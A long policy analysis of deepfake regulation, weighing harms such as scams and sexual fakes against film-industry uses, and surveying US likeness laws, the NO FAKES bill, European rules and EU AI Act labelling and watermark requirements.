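Scams that clearly depend on impersonation are a small part of the total. AI-related scams on businesses, in which criminals often pose as an executive, cost about $30 million, and calls faking a relative in distress cost just over $5 million. But a single fraud can cost nearly as much as all of these business scams reported to the FBI in 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a case in Hong Kong in which a firm lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every colleague was a deepfake.

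Financial loss is a poor measure of some of these crimes, because a victim such as a teenager threatened with a fake nude may lose no money. Extortion, which includes threats of exposure, was the second most common crime type among the AI-related complaints, with 1,764, but it accounted for only a third of one percent of the losses.

Political deception is harder still to count, and most of the evidence is individual cases. The Copyright Office lists a robocall in President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in a primary, and a fake video of a union leader urging members to reject a contract he had negotiated. Knowing how many people saw such a fake is not enough to tell how many changed their vote. Politicians also do harm when they dismiss genuine footage as fake, and a count of fakes would not include that harm.

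Counts of laws are easier to find, but they reflect lawmakers' concern more than the harm deepfakes cause. By July 2025, 45 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 had laws on political ones, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

### The harm a rule prevents

Suppose someone could add up all the harm from deepfakes and all the value of generative video to film. The comparison still wouldn't show whether to adopt any particular rule, because no rule would eliminate every deepfake and few would stop every film. A legislator needs to compare the changes that the rule would cause:

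harm prevented > lawful work stopped + extra cost of the lawful work that continues

The harm prevented depends on how much harm the rule covers and on what abusers do next:

harm prevented = D × c × (1 − s)

D is the yearly harm from the kind of abuse the rule targets. A share c of that harm is done with tools or by people the rule can reach. A share s of the reachable harm happens anyway, because abusers switch to another tool.

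In a hypothetical country, deepfakes do 1,000 points of harm a year, 600 of them from sexual deepfakes, and generative video is worth 5,000 points a year to the film industry. The numbers are invented and the point is an arbitrary unit. If we compare only the totals, the benefit is five times the harm, and regulation looks like a mistake.

A broad rule might let only licensed users have tools that can put a real person's face into a video. It would cover 80% of all the harm, or 800 points. It would also stop 300 points of lawful work, much of it by solo filmmakers who can't get a licence, and add a burden of 200 points to everyone else's work.

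A narrow rule instead requires suppliers to block realistic sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented. It covers 40% of the harm from sexual deepfakes, or 240 points, and reduces filmmakers' gains by 10 points, mainly because filters wrongly block some love scenes.

| Share of reached harm that switches | Broad rule: harm prevented | Broad rule: net result | Narrow rule: harm prevented | Narrow rule: net result |
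|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | +300 | 240 | +230 |
| 20% | 640 | +140 | 192 | +182 |
| 50% | 400 | −100 | 120 | +110 |
| 80% | 160 | −340 | 48 | +38 |

If nobody can switch, the broad rule is better, even though it does 50 times as much damage to lawful work. The narrow rule becomes better once 12.5% of the harm switches. Beyond 37.5%, the broad rule does more damage than good, while the narrow one stays worthwhile until about 96%. The calculation leaves out the 5,000 points that film gains from the technology because neither rule puts all of them at risk.

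Narrow rules don't always pass this test. If a crude filter also blocked medical dramas and war films, and the loss rose from 10 points to 150, the narrow rule would also fail at 37.5%. How well the filter works may therefore matter as much as how carefully the legislature drafts the definition.

Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, and the inequality won't produce a precise answer for a real bill. It still helps identify what people disagree about. A campaigner who supports the broad rule and a studio lawyer who opposes it may agree about the harm of deepfakes and disagree only about s.

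### How easily abusers switch

The Grok episode offers some mixed evidence on switching. Undressing apps existed long before December 2025, so anyone determined to make such pictures could already do so. Yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold once users saw that they could get an edit by replying to a post. Many of them had presumably not used other tools before, which suggests that much of the casual abuse happens because it is convenient. A rule that makes it even slightly harder could prevent a good deal of it.

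On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but continued to produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. Nobody outside the company could count those images, so the fall in public posts is only an upper limit on how much the restrictions reduced the total.

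Still, a user who moves from a public reply to a private app may do less harm, because fewer people see the picture. The share s should therefore measure the proportion of harm that continues, not the proportion of users who find another tool. If half the users switch and each then does half as much harm as before, s is 25%.

Determined abusers can run an open-weight model at home, so restricting commercial services will barely hinder them as long as open-weight models remain nearly as good as commercial ones. But it will hinder an effects house that relies on those services and won't use an unapproved tool. This is the worst case for a broad rule, which would constrain law-abiding users but barely affect the most dangerous ones.

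A law against publishing a sexual fake has a different weakness, which is that the police have to identify the publisher. This is a bigger problem than offenders changing software, which doesn't help them because publication is illegal whichever tool made the video.

### The video recorder analogy

Opponents of restrictions on tools often point out that generative video has substantial lawful uses, and they cite *Sony v. Universal*. Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that people used to copy television programmes. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It held that selling a copying device did not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the device was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", and found that recording a programme to watch later was generally such a use.

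The analogy with the video recorder is understandable. Generative video has legitimate uses, such as removing parked vans from a shot or extending a crowd, and the supplier of a general tool can't know what each customer will do with it. The studios also misjudged their own interests, since home video later earned them a great deal of money. A legislature that weighed only the uses already known in 1984 would have undervalued the recorder, and one that did the same today might undervalue generative video.

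But *Sony* was a copyright decision. The Court adapted a doctrine from patent law to decide who was liable under an existing statute, and it left Congress free to write a different rule. Congress did so in 1992 for digital audio recorders, which must include a system that limits serial copying. So the case doesn't give developers a general right to sell anything that has a lawful use.

Sony had no control over its video recorders after selling them, whereas the provider of an online video model receives every prompt and can refuse it, much as X eventually did with requests for bikini images. If a provider can block unlawful uses with little effect on lawful ones, the lawful uses don't justify ignoring the unlawful ones. The comparison with Sony fits open-weight models better, because their developers also lose control once people have downloaded them.

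The case also doesn't help someone who promotes the harmful use. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for distributing file-sharing software to promote infringement, even though the software had lawful uses. A company that advertises an app for digitally undressing classmates would be in a similar position.

The harms are also very different. In *Sony*, the studios hadn't shown that recording programmes to watch later would cost them much, and money could have compensated them if it had. Money can't fully compensate someone for a fake sexual video that keeps reappearing. The *Sony* test depends only on whether a product has substantial lawful uses, which generative video clearly does. It doesn't account for how much harm a safeguard would prevent or what drawbacks it would have. The case is therefore a good argument against banning the tools outright,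 but a weak one against requiring filters.

### People who never consented

Many people will object to weighing creative gains against misuse at all. A studio gains from cheaper effects, while the person in a sexual deepfake gets nothing and never agreed to take part. Weighing the two treats her humiliation as something a studio's savings can offset. Campaigners argue that sexual deepfakes belong in the same category as assault, and nobody would allow a certain number of assaults to make film sets cheaper.

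The EU has accepted much of this view. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, classes intimate material made without consent as "sexual violence and abuse". Euronews cites a study which found that threats to post such material raise the odds of suicide plans, suicide attempts and self-harm. Weighing these harms against the creative gains is also biased towards the gains, because studios can document their savings precisely, while officials who can't put a value on a victim's distress may count it as zero.

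This objection is strong enough to change how lawmakers should use the inequality. They can first decide that people have a right not to appear in sexual fakes, whatever the savings. They can then consider the savings when choosing the rule that protects this right with the least burden on lawful work.

The film industry often loses very little from bans on misuse. A production that puts an actor's likeness into a nude scene should already have written consent, so a ban on doing this without consent mostly prohibits things responsible studios don't do. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and excludes material made with explicit consent. It also doesn't cover edits to existing intimate footage that don't increase the exposure or change the sexual activity, so an effects artist could replace the background in a consenting actor's love scene.

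The conflict doesn't always disappear. Suppose a director makes a drama about a living politician's affair and uses a model to give the lead actor the politician's face in a sex scene. The actor consents, but the politician doesn't. No rule can satisfy both the director and the politician, and a lawmaker who regards sexual fakes as violence will probably tell the director to use make-up or keep the sex off screen. Open-weight models create another conflict, because preventing their abuse might require keeping them from everyone, including filmmakers.

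Defenders of narrow drafting should also account for the victims it can leave without protection. In Tech Policy Press's *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, says that requiring the victim to be identifiable sets a "significantly higher threshold" for protection. For example, a woman might recognise her own body in a fake that omits her face but struggle to prove that it shows her.

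### How lawmakers have recorded the benefits

Legislatures usually list the lawful uses in a preamble or findings but rarely estimate their value. A court may consult the list when a provision is unclear.

The AI Act protects artistic freedom as a right. According to the European Commission's *Recital 134*, the duty to disclose deepfakes should not be taken to suggest that using AI impedes freedom of expression or of the arts. Where a deepfake is part of an evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work, the disclosure must not hamper the audience's enjoyment. The recital does not mention film, though a feature film is an obvious example of a fictional work. The recital also requires safeguards for the rights of third parties, so a work's status as art does not settle a dispute with the person shown. National law can be much stricter. Germany requires consent to distribute a recognisable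 image of someone, and DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026) argues that Germany's exception for art will rarely apply to deepfakes.

The EU weighed the drawbacks more explicitly when it banned AI systems for making intimate deepfakes. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, but the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok images, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the recitals, the EU concedes that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It justifies the ban as "closely tailored", partly because providers of general tools have to take only reasonable and adequate measures, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* shows. It also specifies that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing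 the technical ability to generate or alter video. This reasoning comes close to putting the inequality into words, but it doesn't include estimates of the quantities. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it's too early to know how many abusers will switch.

New Jersey's 2025 deepfake law includes legislative findings, which Counsel Stack reproduces, that the technology has "numerous valid and appropriate uses", such as criticism, comment, satire, parody, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. The list doesn't mention film or any other kind of entertainment. Most of it matches the examples of fair use in the US Copyright Act, so the drafters probably borrowed it from there and may not have considered visual effects.

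The omission does little harm in this law. The words "such as" leave the list open, and the findings mention creators' First Amendment rights. The criminal penalties are aimed at deepfakes made to commit or further a crime, and de-aging a consenting actor isn't a crime. But another state might copy the list into a law that prohibits deepfakes more generally and exempts only the named uses, and a studio would then have to argue that a fantasy series counts as comment or scholarship.

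The U.S. Copyright Office gives creative uses more attention, though still not much. In its 2024 report, which covers digital replicas in general, the Office recognises that they can support creative work, help people with disabilities, and let performers license their likenesses. The country singer Randy Travis, for example, lost much of his speech after a stroke and used AI to release his first song in over a decade. Film comes up in a footnote, where the Motion Picture Association compares replicas to the make-up and prosthetics that have long made actors resemble the people they portray. The comparison works well for a biographical film with a consenting actor, but it leaves out the person portrayed, whom a replica copies far more closely than make-up does.

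The Office concluded that the US needs a federal law against unauthorised replicas. The law it proposes would impose liability for distributing a replica but not for creating one, so a production could test a face privately before seeking permission. To protect free speech, the Office prefers that courts balance the interests in each case, because categorical exemptions could be too broad or too rigid. Balancing would let a victim challenge an abusive film that an exemption might protect. It would also leave a small production unsure whether its film was lawful until a court ruled, and an insurer might not be willing to wait that long.

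## Likeness laws and their exceptions for films

American filmmakers have long portrayed real people without asking them. The law most likely to stop them was the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, image, likeness or voice. It lets an actor sue a company that prints his face on a cereal box without permission, but legislatures and courts kept it from applying to films. Since 2020, several states have created another right that applies to films containing digital replicas. These states still exempt some storytelling, but the wording of their laws varies so much that the same film can be lawful in one state and of uncertain legality in another.

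### When an actor plays a real person

In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), a US Army sergeant claimed that the hero of *The Hurt Locker* was based on his life without his permission. A federal appeals court ruled for the filmmakers, noting that the film, unlike an advertisement, didn't propose a sale. Two years later, in *De Havilland v. FX*, Olivia de Havilland lost a similar case over *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. A California court held that creative works keep their constitutional protection even when they make money.

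Benjamin Sheffner, the MPA lawyer, writes that the law seemed settled by 2019 (in Binker Cosen and colleagues). But winning a likeness case could still take years. When a convicted murderer sued the Lifetime channel over a docudrama, a court at first barred the broadcast, and Lifetime needed eight years and several appeals to win. Several states, including Ohio and Arkansas, had therefore written exemptions for films, books and songs into their statutes, so that a producer could point to a clear rule instead of arguing the First Amendment from scratch.

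In *De Havilland* and *Sarver*, an actor played the part. A replica uses the person's own face and voice, so *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977) may be a better precedent. In that case a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act, and the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from his claim. Appeals courts later ruled for college athletes whose avatars appeared in video games. According to a footnote by Jennifer Rothman in the same symposium issue, one judge worried at a hearing that a studio might otherwise recreate Tom Cruise in a new *Mission: Impossible* without hiring him. *De Havilland* and *Sarver* establish that a studio may cast someone as Cruise, but they don't settle whether it may use Cruise's own face.

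Legislators also had to contend with Section 230, the part of a 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property, but appeals courts disagree about whether that includes state likeness claims. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled that it does not, so a performer there could have a valid claim against an anonymous user but no way to make the platform remove the video.

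### From deception to consent

New York acted first, in 2020, with a narrow rule about dead performers. It covered replicas that played a fictional character in a scripted film or series, or that performed music live. It applied only if the use was likely to deceive the public into thinking the heirs had authorised it, and a clear disclaimer in the credits and advertising avoided liability. A studio could therefore cast a dead actor as a detective against his family's wishes, as long as it told the audience they hadn't agreed. Sheffner reasonably calls this a consumer-fraud rule more than a property right.

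In December 2025 New York removed the deception test from its likeness law, so heirs can now object to a replica even if it deceives no one. This is the main shift in the new laws, and most of the other states with such laws never had the test.

| Law | Whose replica | What triggers liability | Main limit for films |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2020 | Performers who lived in New York when they died | Likely deception about the heirs' permission | Did not cover a film that showed the performer as herself |
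| New York, 2025 | The same | Lack of consent | Honesty with the audience is no longer a defence by itself |
| Louisiana, 2022 | Living professional performers | A clear and intended impression that the performer is playing a fictional character | Does not cover a performer shown as himself |
| California AB 1836, 2024 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Lack of consent | Listed exceptions, including biographical films |
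| Tennessee ELVIS Act, 2024 | Anyone, living or dead | Knowingly publishing an unauthorised likeness or voice | Listed exceptions, but only where the First Amendment protects the use |
| Illinois, 2024 | Anyone the state's older right of publicity covers | A recording that replaces or competes with one the person would have made | The trigger itself leaves out most incidental uses |
| Montana, 2025 | Montana residents, and for 20 years after death | Modelled on Tennessee | Modelled on Tennessee |

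A consent rule is easier for a producer to apply than a deception rule, because the producer either has a signature or doesn't. But it also gives the person depicted or their heirs a veto, so only the exceptions protect films that the subject would dislike. A deception rule needs fewer exceptions because it doesn't cover honest films.

Illinois law has an unusual trigger that comes closest to what actors fear, a replica doing their job. This trigger is harder to apply to the dead. A singer who died in 1990 would not "otherwise have" recorded a song in 2026, so her heirs may struggle to identify the work the replica replaced.

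New York and California wrote their film rules for the dead and left the living under older law. This is odd because, if Sheffner is right, rules for the dead are harder to defend in court than rules for the living. A court applying strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech by its content, would require a compelling interest and a rule drafted narrowly to serve it. The living can lose work to a replica, and Sheffner concedes that protecting their livelihood might justify restricting speech. He argues that no such interest exists for the dead, and that American law has never let heirs sue over a dead relative's reputation.

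A reasonable reply is that living people also care how their likenesses will be used after they die. An actor who refuses nude scenes for 40 years may want that refusal to hold after his death. Rothman takes this interest seriously but would also consider who should be able to enforce it and for how long. A company that bought the rights from a grandchild may not know what the actor wanted.

Most of these definitions cover only highly realistic replicas. In *Lights, Camera, Legislation*, Miller, Trowell and Vallens (2025) interpret the similar definitions in the California and New York laws on replica contracts the same way, and think an animated version of a performer would probably not count. A director who can't get consent may therefore be able to draw the singer instead.

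### The NO FAKES bill

A national version has been before Congress since 2024. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 20 May, would give everyone a property right in replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Liability would begin when someone makes an unauthorised replica public, as the Copyright Office had recommended. That person would also have to know the replica was unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out. Platforms would instead be covered by a separate notice system.

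Ordinary effects work falls outside the definition of a replica. If the person actually performed, an altered version counts as a replica only if the "fundamental character" of the performance has materially changed. Turning an actress's refusal into a confession would meet that test, but removing a van from behind her wouldn't, and smoothing her skin almost certainly wouldn't.

The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs who could show recent authorised use of the likeness could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 12 times, for a maximum of 70 years. Without such use, they would lose control of the likeness after the first ten years. This is much easier on filmmakers than Tennessee's right, which can last indefinitely if someone keeps exploiting it.

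The main exclusion for films covers replicas that show people as themselves in documentaries and in historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones. Other exclusions cover news, commentary, satire, parody, fleeting uses, and advertisements for works that qualify. The main exclusion does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. It also does not apply to a replica's song synchronised to a film, unless the First Amendment protects that use. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit material.

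Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and replaced the original text with its own. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he raised free-speech concerns, including whether the law might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares or satire from *The Onion*. Chris Coons, Blackburn's Democratic partner on the bill, replied that it had been through hearings, technical review and committee amendments, and was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill.

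A bill can still pass by an ordinary vote after an objection of this kind. But the current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again.

Even if the bill passes, producers may not get one national rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* describes the bill as overriding future state laws on replicas. That would block new laws like the broad bills that at least 12 states considered but did not pass in 2024 and 2025. But producers could still have to follow Tennessee's existing law as well as the federal one.

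### One film in three states

In a hypothetical case, producers plan a film about Ruth Vale, a singer who died in 2022. Her estate refuses consent because the script deals with her addiction. The producers go ahead anyway and use a generative model to give their lead actress Vale's face and voice.

Three parts of the film raise different problems. In one scene Vale argues with her manager in a kitchen in 1985, which viewers will recognise as drama. In another she gives a television interview that never took place, and the effects team has matched the smeared colours of old videotape. The film ends with a new song in Vale's replica voice, which the producers plan to sell separately.

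Which state's law applies depends largely on where Vale lived when she died. Marilyn Monroe's estate lost its claim to her right of publicity in 2012 because a federal appeals court treated her as a New Yorker at her death, when New York gave the dead no such right. This section therefore considers in turn what would apply if Vale had lived in New York, California or Tennessee when she died.

New York's right covers only performers who have died since it took effect in May 2021, which includes Vale. Even so, the 2020 law gave her estate no replica claim over any of these uses, because Vale appears as herself and not as a fictional character, and a recorded song isn't a live performance. Since the 2025 amendment, the estate doesn't need to show deception, so the producers have to find an exception or rely on the First Amendment. The kitchen scene should be safe, since courts have protected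 this kind of biographical drama for decades, but the interview and the song are at greater legal risk.

California's AB 1836 makes the producers liable for an unauthorised replica in a film or sound recording unless an exception applies. One exception covers biographical works, including partly fictional ones, so the kitchen scene carries little legal risk for them. They lose that exception if they intentionally make people believe that "the work" is a genuine recording with Vale in it.

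It isn't clear whether "the work" means the whole film or only the interview. If it means the whole film, the producers are fairly safe, because nobody who buys a ticket for a drama about Vale's life thinks she made it. If a court looks at the interview alone, it may well find a false impression, particularly once a clip circulates online without the rest of the film. The producers could reduce the risk by showing the crew and cameras around the interview or adding a caption.

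The song is the weakest part because, although it may illustrate Vale's life when it plays over the final scene, a single on a streaming service looks like a new Ruth Vale record. The biographical exception was already an awkward fit, and the producers would be sensible to use the actress's own voice if the estate won't agree. They would need the usual copyright licences for the music either way.

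Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar exception for portraying someone as herself, with a similar limit on uses that create a false impression. But the exception applies only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. Producers therefore have to show that the First Amendment protects their use before they can rely on the exception, which was supposed to spare them that argument.

They would probably win it for the kitchen scene by citing *Sarver* and *De Havilland*. The estate would answer that nobody copied the plaintiff's actual face in those cases, and would cite *Zacchini*. A judge might need a trial to decide.

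| Part of the film | New York, 2020 law | New York since 2025 | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen scene | No replica claim | Probably lawful | Lawful under the biographical exception | Probably lawful, after a First Amendment argument |
| Fake interview | No replica claim | Doubtful | Depends on whether the court judges the clip or the film | Doubtful for the same reason, with the First Amendment argument on top |
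| Song sold separately | No replica claim | Doubtful | Probably needs consent | Probably needs consent |

The federal bill as introduced would treat the kitchen scene much as California does. It would be stricter about the interview, because the exclusion would not apply if the replica created a false impression, whether or not the producers intended one. For the song over the final scene, the producers would have to show that the First Amendment protects the use, as in Tennessee. Record companies would clearly benefit from that clause.

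If the producers cast a lookalike and use make-up, none of these replica rules applies, and they can tell the same story about Vale's addiction, including anything unfair to her. The laws are therefore hard to defend as protection for a dead person's reputation. They make more sense as control over a particular asset, a convincing copy of the person's face and voice.

### Who should control a portrayal

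Sheffner fears that producers will drop stories about real people before anyone sues. He points to CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights of about 270 clients, many of them dead, including James Dean, Albert Einstein, Rosa Parks and Oscar Wilde. Because such a company makes its money from licensing, it has an incentive to object to any unlicensed film, and a small producer has reason to give in.

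How serious this is depends on how long the right lasts. Wilde, Einstein and Dean all died more than 70 years ago, so under a limit like the one in the federal bill, no such company could claim rights in their likenesses. Parks died in 2005 and could remain protected for decades. A biographical exception should still allow a film about her part in the Montgomery bus boycott, but Sheffner argues that an exception helps only if a producer can tell in advance that it applies. His evidence comes from older lawsuits and the wording of the statutes, not from abandoned films. That is normal for an argument about chilled speech, since abandoned films leave few traces, but it means that nobody knows how large the effect is.

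The MPA has endorsed the NO FAKES bill, along with Google, OpenAI and SAG-AFTRA, as Sheffner records. The endorsement weakens any claim that studios can't accept a replica right, though it doesn't contradict Sheffner, who writes for himself. Studios probably prefer a federal law with written exclusions to a growing collection of state laws like Tennessee's. Outsiders are also copying the films they own and the stars they employ. Independent producers would benefit less from such a law, because they would have to guess how the "false impression" clause applies to each scene, while a studio's legal department can assess it.

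The bill's takedown system is a bigger problem for small producers than its definition of a replica. If Vale's estate complains about a trailer, a video platform that wants to keep its protection from liability has to remove it, along with later uploads that match its digital fingerprint. The 2026 version lets the filmmaker object, after which the platform restores the trailer unless the estate sues. But according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a filmmaker who knowingly misrepresents that an exclusion applies would owe at least $25,000 per objection, and failing to consider in good faith whether one applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A filmmaker who has honestly considered this should be safe, but many will still leave the trailer offline because of the potential penalty.

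Performers have a strong reply to the argument that likeness laws would discourage filmmakers from telling some stories. An actress who plays Ruth Vale has to interpret her and brings her own talent to the part, whereas a replica uses the face and voice that Vale spent a career making valuable. The federal bill's biographical exclusion also covers living subjects. A studio could make a film about a living star, fill the leading role with her replica, and pay her nothing, provided the audience understood that she hadn't taken part. Actors fear this kind of substitution most. *Zacchini* suggests that a legislature could restrict it without violating the First Amendment. If the exception didn't cover replicas of living performers in leading roles, filmmakers could still cast actors in those roles.

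The music industry supports the bill for related reasons. The RIAA, the record labels' trade group, welcomed the committee's vote in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act as Broad Consensus Pushes Landmark* (2026), as did the Recording Academy, the musicians' body behind the Grammys, in *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee*. But a label and a singer don't always want the same control. Rothman notes that Tennessee lets a company with a recording contract enforce the rights in an artist's voice. That helps a singer who can't afford to sue, but it may not suit one who wants to license a replica to someone else.

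Rothman thinks deceptive fakes do harm even with consent, so she would reorganise likeness law around deception. In Binker Cosen and colleagues, she argues that the 2025 version of the federal bill did nothing to stop the public being deceived and might encourage deception by creating a market in licensed fakes. She would also allow some unauthorised replicas, especially in creative stories about historical events that don't deceive anyone. She thinks free-speech protection should be weakest when a fake passes as authentic.

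The 2026 text partly addresses Rothman's concerns, because its biographical exclusion depends on whether the replica creates a false impression. But deception matters only when the maker lacked consent, since its only effect is to remove a defence. A politician could still license a fake video of himself at a flood he never visited, and the bill would not cover it because he agreed. The bill also lets an "authorized representative" sign a replica licence of up to ten years for a living adult, provided the licence describes the uses. This leaves room for the consent that exists only on paper that Rothman warns about.

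Her test works well for that flood video and less well for feature films. The 62-year-old actor whose face appears on a stand-in running up a staircase has consented, and the effects team hopes viewers will think he did the running. That is literally deception, and filmmakers have done the same with stunt doubles for a century. Rothman's own examples of harmless replicas include the young Tom Hanks in *Here*, where the audience knew or could easily guess what the filmmakers had done. A deception rule for films would need to distinguish false beliefs about who ran up some stairs, which are part of watching fiction, from false beliefs about what happened in the world, which can last after the film ends. That lasting effect is why Vale's fake interview is more troubling than her kitchen argument.

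### Satire in the courts

Courts have so far given filmmakers little guidance on these laws. As of 2026, Sheffner knew of no lawsuit under the replica provisions that five states had enacted since 2020. The nearest case is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which a federal court in New York let two voice actors proceed with a lawsuit against a company that sold clones of their voices. The actors relied on the state's much older privacy statute, and the case concerns a commercial voice product, so it is little guide to how a judge would treat a film.

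Laws on election deepfakes show how a satire exception can fail. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris insulted her own candidacy. California then passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. It allowed satire and parody only if they carried a label saying that the material had been manipulated, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls argued that a label that large would leave no room for the joke.

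A federal court struck down the law in 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Rothman notes that the judge found it both underinclusive and discriminatory towards particular viewpoints. A law is underinclusive if it doesn't restrict other speech that does the same harm. The ruling complicates the usual advice to draft narrowly, because a legislature that targets only fakes of candidates may have to explain why it ignores equally damaging fakes of other people. Targeting every fake, however, will restrict more lawful speech.

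Minnesota's law fared better against the same plaintiff. It covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and a federal judge held in January 2025 that Kohls couldn't challenge it because his openly labelled parodies fell outside it. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Still, the comparison favours including deception in the definition. Minnesota didn't need to tell Kohls how to label parodies that nobody believed, because its law didn't cover them.

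The federal replica bill follows the California pattern of covering satire and then excluding it. It excludes "bona fide" satire or parody that is consistent with the public interest. A judge would have to decide which satire is genuine and what the public interest requires, and politicians on both sides would probably disagree with the answer. Cruz's worry about *The Onion* is therefore plausible, although most of its obvious jokes would surely qualify for the exclusion. Deleting "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" would address much of the objection and barely weaken performers' protection.

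These election rulings don't automatically apply to films. Courts give political speech about candidates their strongest protection, and an election law protects voters, whereas a replica law can also protect a performer's income. A judge could strike down California's label rule and uphold a ban on replacing a living actor without contradiction. Laws covering the dead can't be justified by a performer's income, so the *Kohls* reasoning threatens them more.

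### Denmark and its neighbours

Denmark has taken the consent approach further than any American state. In 2025 its government proposed amending copyright law so that anyone, famous or not, could object to the publication of a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body. Performers would get separate protection against imitations of their performances, and the rights would last for 50 years after death. Objections would be based on lack of consent, so a person wouldn't have to prove deception, damage to reputation or lost income.

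The Danish government promised that parody and satire would remain lawful. That protects cartoonists and late-night comedians, who were the most likely to object. It does less for the producers of the Ruth Vale film, which is meant to move people, not mock anyone. American drafters listed biographical works separately because the film industry took part in the discussions. Without a similar exception, a Danish court would have to protect such a film through the general right to free expression, and the producers would face the same uncertainty as in Tennessee.

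A likeness law can test for both consent and deception. In September 2025, Italy made it a crime to distribute AI-made or AI-altered material without the person's consent, but only if it can deceive people about its authenticity and causes unjust harm, as DLA Piper explains. Requiring all three conditions suits an offence that carries one to five years in prison. The kitchen scene would almost certainly not meet them. The estate could still bring a civil case, because Italian law separately requires close relatives' consent to use a dead person's image.

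The countries also differ on how long protection lasts after death. In Germany, relatives can enforce a person's right to their image for ten years, with further protection against serious distortions of the person's life. Spain protects honour, privacy and image for 80 years. Suppose a film about another singer, who died in 2015, were released across Europe in 2026. The basic German term would have expired, but the Spanish one would have almost 70 years left. The producer would need the family's permission in Spain for a scene that might not need it in Germany.

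## Labelling rules and how they treat films

A labelling rule informs viewers about how footage was made. Unlike a likeness law, which lets people object to replicas of themselves, it can apply even when everyone on screen has consented or no real person appears. The most detailed example is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its duties matter for film. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it. Deployers, who use those systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes to viewers.

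Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), offered the guidelines in 23 languages by 5 November and describes them as adopted.

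An American production comes under these rules if it plans to release its film in the EU. The deployer is normally the production company or effects house, not the artist who follows its instructions. A broadcaster that only transmits the finished film is not a deployer. Netflix may have enough control to count as a deployer, because it approves uses of AI in the films it commissions.

### Marks that software can read

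Providers can mark a video in two main ways. They can attach metadata, a record stored in the file alongside the picture, and sign it cryptographically so that any later change to the record can be detected. Provenance data, meaning information about where a file came from, usually takes this form. Providers can also embed a watermark, a pattern in the picture too faint to see. Anyone can delete metadata by saving the video in another format, while a watermark stays with the picture but is harder to read reliably.

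A simple watermark shows what film work does to such marks. The software makes a secret pattern p, with a value of +1 or −1 for each pixel, and adds a little of it to the brightness x:

x′ = x + a p

To look for the watermark, a detector that knows the pattern subtracts the average brightness and then averages p × x′ over the picture. The result is close to a if the watermark is present and close to zero if it isn't, because the positive and negative values then nearly cancel out. The typical random error is σ/√n, where σ measures how much the brightness varies and n is the number of pixels.

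Suppose a is 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and σ is 50. In a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, the error is about 0.05, so the watermark is about 19 times larger than the error and easy to detect. In a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the error is 0.5, so the watermark is only twice as large, and an unmarked patch would score that high by chance about once in 40 tries. Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated, but they also become harder to detect when less of the marked picture survives. An artist who removes a parked van keeps only the patch of generated wall, then adds grain and changes the colour, which can erase the watermark unintentionally.

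The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission lets providers choose their technique, but those that sign its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* commit to using both signed metadata and a watermark for video, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements. They must also offer a way to detect the marks, free with limited exceptions, and make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the rules by the law firm Orrick.

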